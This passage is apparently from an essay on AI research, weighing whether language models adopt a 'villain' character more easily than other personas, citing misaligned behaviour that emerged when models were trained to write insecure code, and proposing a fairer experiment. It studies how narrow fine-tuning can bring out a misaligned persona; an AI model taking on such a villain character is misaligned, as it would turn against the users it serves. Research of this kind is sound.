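A defender of the "true self" could still argue that models may adopt the villain character more easily than any other. Researchers stumbled on it while training models to write insecure code, whereas Ye's team needed an elaborate search to find most of its training sets. If models do adopt the villain more easily, that would be a real leaning, and earlier training could be responsible for it. But the number of training sets found for each behaviour can't show whether they do, because the search methods had different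 budgets and some suited certain behaviours better than others. A fairer test would start from one model, use equally explicit examples of each character, and measure how many it takes to make the assistant adopt each one. Repeating this with models trained on different amounts of text about human villains would show whether that text had made the villain easier to bring out.
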